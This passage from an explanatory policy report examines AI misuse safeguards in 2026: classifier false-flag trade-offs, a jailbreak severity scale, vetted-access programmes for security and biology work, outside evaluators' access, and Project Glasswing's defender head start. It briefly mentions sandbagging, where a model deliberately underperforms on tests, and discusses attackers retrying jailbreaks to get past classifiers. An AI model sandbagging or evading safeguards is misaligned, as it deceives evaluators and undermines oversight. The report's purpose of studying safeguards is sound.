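If each false flag costs $1, the first move is worthwhile when a missed session causes more than about $13,300 of harm on average, and the second when it causes more than $100,000. These figures count only harm that the weaker model couldn't have helped cause. The risk of a petty fraud would not justify the strict setting, but even a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic would.

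At the middle setting, 95% of all sessions run normally but only a quarter of the specialists' sessions do, so the overall fallback rate understates the problem for specialists. OpenAI has warned of similar friction with Astra, including for work with no obvious link to security, such as long-running agent tasks.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Catching 9 attempts in 10 therefore protects much less than it seems to, unless the supplier also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

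A classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately can help both groups. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The company checked that the new version still "generally" catches harmful requests, but it didn't publish how often it misses them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the improvement for ordinary users came with more missed harmful requests.

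### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Developers and governments have had no shared way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Some jailbreaks only produce answers within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to do harm. Others unlock one specific harmful ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. When the US government acted against Fable 5 over a single reported bypass, Anthropic argued that the bypass was of the mildest kind.

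Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
2. How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
3. How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
4. How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

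Assessors add up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level if it seems too low for the danger, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

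When the scores are added, a jailbreak that unlocks a single catastrophic ability can get a modest total because it is narrow, which is presumably why assessors may raise the level. A score can also go out of date quickly, since a secret technique gets 0 on the fourth question but full marks as soon as somebody posts it online. Anthropic would often be scoring jailbreaks of its own products, and a low score would spare it an expensive response. A shared scale would at least make that bias easier to spot, since Amazon or a government could score the same jailbreak and compare.

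### Biology and the two thresholds

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Harmful and useful work are especially hard to tell apart in biology. For example, producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic calculated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. Since August, Fable 5 has been able to explain a lab result to a patient, but it still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design to a weaker model.

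The case for blocking so much depends on whether AI helps people do dangerous biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned some participants to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

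This is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It fits Bean and colleagues' finding that people using models for medical advice got much less from them than the models could provide. But the result doesn't show that AI gave no help. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double). The models they tested were also about a year older than Fable 5.

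Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people like the ones in this trial, or slightly better trained. A model crosses it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The Batch reported that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether Mythos 5 could do this. In September the company treated a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the threshold. The uncertainty makes little practical difference because Anthropic has committed to keeping the safeguards for this threshold whatever other companies do.

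The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, at every stage from design to release. The Hong trial provides almost no evidence about such a team. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 using expert testers, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the threshold, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

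In August Anthropic also said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Both statements can be true, because a model can save an expert months of work without being able to replace one. A model below the threshold can therefore still be far from safe without safeguards.

### Could the tests miss a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. There are good reasons for this doubt. Trials can be slow. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Automated tests are faster, but they can't measure further improvement once a model gets a perfect score, as Astra did. OpenAI's framework also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in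 a test than it would in real use. If OpenAI can't rule this out, it plans to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities.

A developer could leave a gap between the last safe test result and the threshold, so that a jump in capability would still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold buffer, but dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

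One partial answer is to apply safeguards before tests show they are needed, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Before the launch, Anthropic found that its newest models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's shell better than specialised biology models could, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do so. This unexpected ability mattered less than it might have because Anthropic already planned for Fable 5 to pass nearly all biology requests to a weaker model. However, this safeguard also meant that biologists could not use Fable 5 in their work.

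Broad blocking protects against surprises only in areas where a developer already expects trouble. If a model turned out to have a dangerous capability that no classifier covers, Anthropic or OpenAI could add a block within days of finding out, since both host their models, but they could not take back what users had already learned.

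## How are trusted users chosen and checked?

If Fable 5 keeps passing a virologist's questions to a weaker model, vetted access gives her a way to show that she isn't trying to start an epidemic. The supplier checks who she is and what she does, then loosens the safeguards for her while keeping them in place for everyone else.

OpenAI began choosing and checking trusted users for security work in February 2026, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The wording doesn't show what the request is for, so the supplier has to learn what it can from the person making it.

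### One firm's application

Suppose a small company sells penetration tests, in which it breaks into clients' systems with their permission. It wants Claude's help, but the public version keeps blocking the work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains what the company has to do.

An administrator submits one application for the whole firm, with its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also needs a passport or similar ID, and may have to take a live selfie. The firm then describes its work and asks for one of three access tiers. Penetration testing belongs in the middle tier, Red Team Access.

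The firm must then show that it does this work. One strong piece of evidence is enough, such as accreditation from CREST, an industry body that assesses testing companies, or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Anthropic wants evidence it can confirm with an independent source, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

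The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices, limits outgoing network traffic and uses a sign-in method that resists phishing. It has to replace its API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. Anthropic's console can verify some settings and keeps a workspace inactive until those settings are correct. Anthropic seems to rely on the firm's word for the background checks.

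Anthropic aims to decide on each application within two weeks, though high demand has caused delays. If it approves the application, up to 75 people from the team named in it can write exploits and attack systems they have permission to test. Extortion, mass destruction of data and a few other activities remain off limits in every tier.

Approval covers only the firm's own systems. To work for clients, which is its whole business, the firm needs a second approval for a "managed service", where its staff operate Claude and clients see only finished reports. Anthropic continues to monitor for misuse and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet let people review the flags that automated monitors raise, so for now Anthropic admits to the programme only Bedrock customers who are exempt from data retention.

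### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's programme started as a pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex and had an invitation-only level for teams that needed more access. OpenAI then made versions of its models for vetted users. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, noted that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders at the end of April, two weeks after Anthropic launched its own programme. IT Brief New Zealand described its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as trained to be more permissive on security requests for a smaller and more closely monitored group. OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most teams.

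OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red tiers. The table compares these with Anthropic's tiers and with both companies' biology programmes.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
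| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Attacks on systems such as power grids as a test, for up to 25 people |
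| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organisations with a business contract, and US university labs | Models built for life-science research, in two tiers |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life scientists | Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards |

OpenAI and Anthropic limit individuals in different ways. OpenAI gives a freelance researcher in its Blue tier fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards on its strongest general model. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in every tier but varies the permitted tasks, so the same freelancer could use Mythos to take apart malware but not to develop exploits. OpenAI's method is safer when a classifier misjudges a task, since a weaker model can do less harm. Anthropic's method gives a lone defender a stronger model, but it relies on classifiers to separate confirming a flaw from exploiting it, which is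 hard because the surest way to confirm a flaw is to trigger it.

OpenAI built a separate family of models for biology. *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the family opened in April to qualified customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Request access* lists the criteria: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The person submitting the form also goes through a government ID check. Organisations that only need OpenAI's ordinary models for biology can apply to a different tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

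GPT-Rosalind has a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and a Research tier for frontier biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring than Research users. OpenAI has vetted Research users more thoroughly, so it can monitor them a little less. At a US university, the head of a laboratory applies on its behalf, and approval covers only that laboratory.

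By the start of September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its newer biology programme, in partnership with the US government. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invitation-only, but life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Neither company states on its programme pages how many applicants it has admitted or refused, so it is hard to judge how strict any of these checks are. AppSec Santa's author was blocked on Claude one morning and approved that afternoon, and Anthropic's current target for Defense Access is two days. A quick answer helps a defender in the middle of an attack, but it also suggests that the lowest tier involves little beyond matching a person to some documents.

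### Records and refusals

Vetted users often have good reasons not to want records kept. A security team's conversations with a model may amount to a list of unfixed flaws, which would help an attacker who stole it. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the supplier stores nothing. Anthropic now admits these organisations for internal work if they hold an exemption for its strongest models. The 30-day rule still applies by default to everyone else on Mythos.

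OpenAI handles data retention separately, so joining Daybreak or GPT-Rosalind doesn't provide zero retention. Organisations that already have zero retention must set up a further monitoring arrangement before using GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but university labs using GPT-Rosalind have different terms.

Anthropic is also introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer stores the data and automated monitoring runs on it there. By default, the customer's own staff review any flags that need human attention. This should work well against a rogue employee of an honest company, since the employer knows what the employee is supposed to be doing. It is much weaker against a front company, because the reviewers work for the company under suspicion.

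Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved users complain when a legitimate request is blocked. Anthropic (2026) told one customer to report such cases through a form for suspected false positives. It offers less to applicants it refuses, who can reapply after seven days with better evidence. OpenAI lets some applicants try again, but warns that its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants for GPT-Rosalind must follow the instructions in their decision notice or ask support to explain them.

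None of these routes leads to anyone outside the company. OpenAI has a reason not to tell applicants which check they failed, because a fraudster could use that information to prepare for it. But an honest applicant whose documents show different surnames can't fix the problem if no one tells her what it is. Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty by publishing a list of the evidence it accepts.

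### What the documents prove

A passport and a live selfie are good evidence that the applicant is the person named on the account. A business registration shows that a company exists, and an old test report shows that it has done similar work. Because this evidence is about the past, it can't show that the owner of the next target has consented, that the person using the account next month will be the one who was checked, or that a trusted employee won't sell what the model finds.

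Companies use other controls for those gaps. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to register a hardware security key, a small device whose secret nobody can copy to another machine. The key makes accounts much harder to steal but doesn't stop an owner who turns to crime. Users who stop meeting the requirement can lose their approval. To address consent, Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but the company can't easily check whether this happens.

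Limits on the number of users help with both theft and dishonesty. Suppose that each account has a 1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands. The chance that this happens to at least one of an organisation's $n$ accounts is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a firm has a 1% chance of losing control of any given account, its chance of losing control of at least one is 22% with 25 accounts, 53% with 75 and over 99% with 500. The 1% is invented, and accounts within one firm aren't independent, but the pattern explains why Anthropic caps the number of accounts in the more dangerous tiers. Defense Access has no default cap, so a large company that enrols everybody will probably lose control of an account eventually. That tier must therefore include only abilities that the public could survive an outsider having.

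Banks have worked on a similar problem for decades. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, an online essay, compares Anthropic's programme to a bank's customer checks, in which the bank learns what is normal for each customer and examines risky customers more closely. Banks must also report suspicious activity to a government agency, which can combine reports from several banks. AI companies have no widely used equivalent, so a hacker banned by one company may look like a new customer to another.

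Many companies that make DNA to order check the buyer and also compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens, so they may refuse an order even from a respectable customer. The closest equivalent in AI is a classifier that stays on after a user has been vetted. IntuitionLabs notes that Mythos 5.1 keeps classifiers for the same categories as Fable 5. However, a DNA company ships to an address, usually that of an institution with its own safety rules, whereas anyone with the login can get a model's answers.

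### Known failures

Most of the public evidence that checks fail seems to concern ordinary accounts. Anthropic says that companies copying its models through distillation often use thousands of fake accounts, which suggests that ordinary sign-up checks don't stop a determined group.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a more serious case, in which the researchers hid where they were and what they were working on. Some requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, says that Anthropic's findings met some scepticism. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, because Anthropic holds the records and ordinary research can look like bioweapon research.

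A supplier often can't tell who is behind a customer's requests, so OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for others. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside product and doesn't yet approve any that let the end customer prompt the model.

OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue. It removed the affected individuals, including honest users, and apologised. They could reapply but weren't guaranteed to regain access. OpenAI didn't say in its notice what the fault was or how many accounts it affected, so some people may have had access without a proper check.

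A hostile government is harder to keep out than any of these. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state institute can have a real address, publications and laboratories, so it would pass checks more easily than most amateurs. Vetting is therefore best at keeping out people with few resources, who also had the most trouble using the model, according to the novice trial by Hong and colleagues.

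### People or organisations

A supplier that checks individuals knows exactly whom it has let in and can exclude them later. People with no employer to vouch for them, such as volunteers who maintain free software, can also qualify. But nobody supervises a freelancer, and checking a passport doesn't show whether its holder is competent.

An organisation can offer a longer record than an individual, a legal department that fears lawsuits, and managers who may notice odd behaviour. In an earlier arrangement, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from certain classifiers, looking at the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with policy and information security. But the supplier never meets most of the employees, and the employer's promise may be the only evidence it has about them. IT Brief New Zealand reported that for GPT-5.5-Cyber, individuals had to turn on OpenAI's stronger account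 security, while organisations could instead attest that they used an equivalent.

For exploit development or work with pathogens, it makes sense to check both the organisation and the individual user. Red Team Access partly does this, because the organisation must qualify and only members of the named team may use the model. For reading malware or checking whether a flaw is real, a good check on the individual is probably enough.

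### Evaluators who need more than customers do

Outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, test a model's abilities and safeguards independently of the company that built it. The Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Evaluators may need access that no customer gets, which makes them a more attractive target for thieves than most customers.

The simplest kind is black-box access, where the evaluator asks the model questions and reads its answers. This can uncover bad behaviour but is poor at ruling it out. If 1,000 independent attempts produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 3,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. It is also hard to tell from black-box tests why a model failed. A model that gives no useful answer about a virus may lack the knowledge,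 may be refusing, or may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can train away the refusals and then test what the model can do without them.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Harmful answers to the prompts the evaluator tried | A new jailbreak may leak; somebody may copy abilities through distillation |
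| Fine-tuning | Abilities hidden behind refusals | A version of the model without safeguards now exists |
| Internal signals, such as the model's scores for each possible next word | Possible signs that it recognises a test or is holding back | Richer material for anyone trying to rebuild the model |
| Full weights | Anything the evaluator has the methods to look for | Theft of the whole model, which nobody can undo |

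*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information to do a proper job. The report tries to organise these trade-offs, calling partial access to internal signals "grey-box" and full access to weights, training data and documentation "white-box".

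Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate the severity of seven risks for each of six types of access to a model. The types of access range from asking the model questions to seeing its internals, its training data, the evaluation data and the computers it runs on. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation of the model, bypass of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The researchers then match the risks to technical, procedural or contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

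This lets the two sides argue about one risk at a time, so the developer no longer has to refuse a whole request because of one bad cell in the matrix. Suppose an evaluator wants to study a model's internal signals for a month. An account that expires keeps access from lasting too long, and doing the analysis on the developer's machines makes theft much harder. Neither measure stops the evaluator from accidentally publishing a jailbreak, so the two sides also need to agree on what to publish and when.

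The ratings deserve less confidence. They come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, not from a count of incidents. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access evaluators can expect. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their list of risks is incomplete, and they left out open models and government regulators.

For an outside evaluator, documents can matter as much as access to the model. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio an unredacted version of its chemical and biological risk assessment and 110 pages of other material. SecureBio's own benchmark found that the safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts. SecureBio could have got that figure without the documents, but the benchmark would not have shown it how Anthropic had reached its own conclusions.

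### Who should do the checking?

AI companies currently do most of the checking themselves. They know what their models can do, they hold the logs, and they can approve a simple application within days. But they also sell the product, decide who is refused and hear the complaints, which creates a conflict of interest. The conflict is worse when the applicants are evaluators, because a company may be choosing its own critics.

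A public or shared body could check a firm once on behalf of every supplier, tell suppliers about bans and hear appeals. It would probably be slower, and its mistakes would matter more, because every supplier would trust an impostor it approved and an honest firm it wrongly refused could not turn to another supplier.

Outside bodies could confirm identities and credentials and hear appeals, while each supplier decided which abilities to unlock and monitored how people used them, since only the supplier sees the traffic. Anthropic already relies on such bodies when it accepts a CREST accreditation, or membership of an international forum for incident-response teams, as proof that a firm is genuine. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common tiers of access. An evaluator whom one company had cleared to study a model's internal signals might then not have to repeat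 the whole vetting process at the next.

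## Does giving defenders early access protect the public?

When an AI company approves a bank's security team for early access to a model, the bank's customers are safer only if the team finds and repairs weaknesses in the bank's software before criminals get a model that can find the same ones.

The argument for giving defenders a head start has four steps. A new capability will spread, because rivals catch up and prices fall. The developer that reaches it first gives defenders early access. The defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses. Attackers who get the capability later then find less to exploit. The argument fails if rivals catch up too quickly, if attackers get early access along with the defenders, if repairs take too long, or if most attacks never depended on those weaknesses.

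### Where the idea comes from

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe took up the same question for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that publishing a discovery helps attackers only if they wouldn't have had it anyway and are able to use it. Its value to defenders depends on how many people start working on a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how easily it can reach everyone at risk. Software flaws are often easy to remedy, because a company can change a few lines of code and send the fix to every customer overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own field, where, for example, no patch can stop people from trusting an AI imitation of a familiar voice on the phone.

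Publication reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, focused instead on the period between a leading developer reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available. She called this period the "adaptation buffer" and argued that society should use it to prepare, because permanently keeping a capability from everyone would require more and more intrusive controls as it got cheaper.

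*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, turned this into advice for developers of AI hacking tools. Under its approach, called differential access, developers would promote access to less risky tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even in the last case, the report recommends looking for ways to give defenders an advantage, which is roughly what Anthropic did about a year later.

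### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its strength in coding and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about (zero-days), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering.

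Anthropic described three vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

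The last kind of result worried Anthropic most. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Mythos Preview could use a flaw to gain limited control over the target, such as the ability to write to a chosen place in its memory, and then combine several of these abilities into a complete attack. They give this as one of the main reasons for the limited release. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

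Anthropic still lacked safeguards it trusted, so it planned to test new ones on a weaker model first. It also said at launch that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Releasing the model publicly that week would have let anyone use it to look for those flaws before developers fixed them.

### Who was admitted to Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could scan their own code and the open-source code they depended on.

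Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners could use their credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. But the volunteers who maintain open-source software also need time to check reports, and the money for them was small compared with the credits.

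On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the best tools.

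About 200 organisations is a tiny fraction of that, but organisations without access can benefit too. A small hospital that runs Linux gets the repair if it installs the update, even without access to Mythos Preview, though this doesn't help with code the hospital commissioned for itself.

The exclusive period was also short. A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with most hacking requests blocked. In October it merged Glasswing into its standing verification programme.

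The programme also created a new risk. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026), Nick Reese of New York University said that the partners were building a database that governments and criminals would want to steal. Anthropic publishes only a hash of each unreleased finding, a digital fingerprint that hides the details of the flaw but lets the company prove later what it knew. Someone who broke into Anthropic or a partner could still find those details.

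### How many flaws have defenders repaired?

On 22 May, Anthropic announced in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

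Repairs were slower in open-source software, where Anthropic did the scanning but relied on maintainers to fix the flaws. It had reported 530 serious flaws to them by then, and they had patched 75. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count left out some patches. But it also admitted to "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

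By November, people disagreed about whether the repairs had caught up. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published the most critical assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, he found only 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Most of the rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

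On its dashboard for the same day, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, almost exactly what the ledger implies. But it counted 629 as patched, nearly three times Garrity's figure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two, explains that the dashboard includes every fix a project has released, whether or not the maintainers replied to the report. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches. The dashboard's count thus rose by 208 in about two months, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 15.

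Neither count includes what partners fixed in their own products. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to survey results Anthropic published in October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the data came from 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had followed. The table compares the available figures.

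| Count | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source ledger, 2 November, without duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | 217 |
| Open-source dashboard, 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 |
| Partner survey plus Anthropic's own verified findings | About 134,500 | Over 9,300 patches |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |

The survey is the weakest of these sources. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. One patch can also close several flaws, so dividing 9,300 by 134,500 doesn't give a reliable repair rate. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, but the company sells the model and nobody outside can check the estimate. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it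 isn't a neutral party either.)

A low repair rate matters less if many of the flaws are trivial. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that Garrity could compare in September as high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had a better experience. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could check immediately.

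Human review is the main bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed about 6,000 of the company's 29,000 candidate flaws by October. Anthropic now sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, so maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

The evidence therefore supports the third step of the argument for companies that own their code and pay engineers to fix it. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported, for example, that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year and credits language models for the volume. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner, but this doesn't show how much of the increase came from Mythos rather than from models that anyone can use. Repairs have clearly fallen behind for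 software that volunteers maintain.

### What attackers did in the meantime

If giving defenders early access works, attackers should find less to exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide by mid-November, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck, which supplied the analysis, attributes most of the increase in recorded flaws to AI.

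A steady share of a much larger total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws mean about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in a year with under 50,000. Attackers also may not have got round to the newest flaws yet. And a flaw that one gang used once counts the same as one that shut down a hundred hospitals, so the count is a poor measure of damage.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate. He took this as a sign that the flaws weren't much use to attackers. A supporter of Glasswing could say that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. The numbers fit both explanations and are too small to support much of a conclusion.

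CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

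This poses two problems for the head-start argument. First, restricting Mythos Preview doesn't stop attackers from downloading ordinary open models, and people whom suppliers never approved can still use hosted models through resold access. Second, and more importantly, finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD doesn't help a company that hasn't installed last year's updates. On the other hand, new kinds of attack may have been absent because defenders still had the better tools. A simpler explanation is that criminals didn't need anything better, and the report's evidence can't show which is correct.

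The effect of the head start depends on what Project Glasswing is compared with, since nobody can observe 2026 without it. If the alternative was to release Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the case for Glasswing is strong, because almost none of the flaws had patches. If Anthropic had kept the model from everyone, there would have been no database to steal and no flood of reports, but the flaws would have remained for the next developer's model to find. Admitting many more defenders at the start would have led to repairs in more private code but also raised the odds of a leak, and the published figures don't show which effect would have been larger.

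### How long does a head start last?

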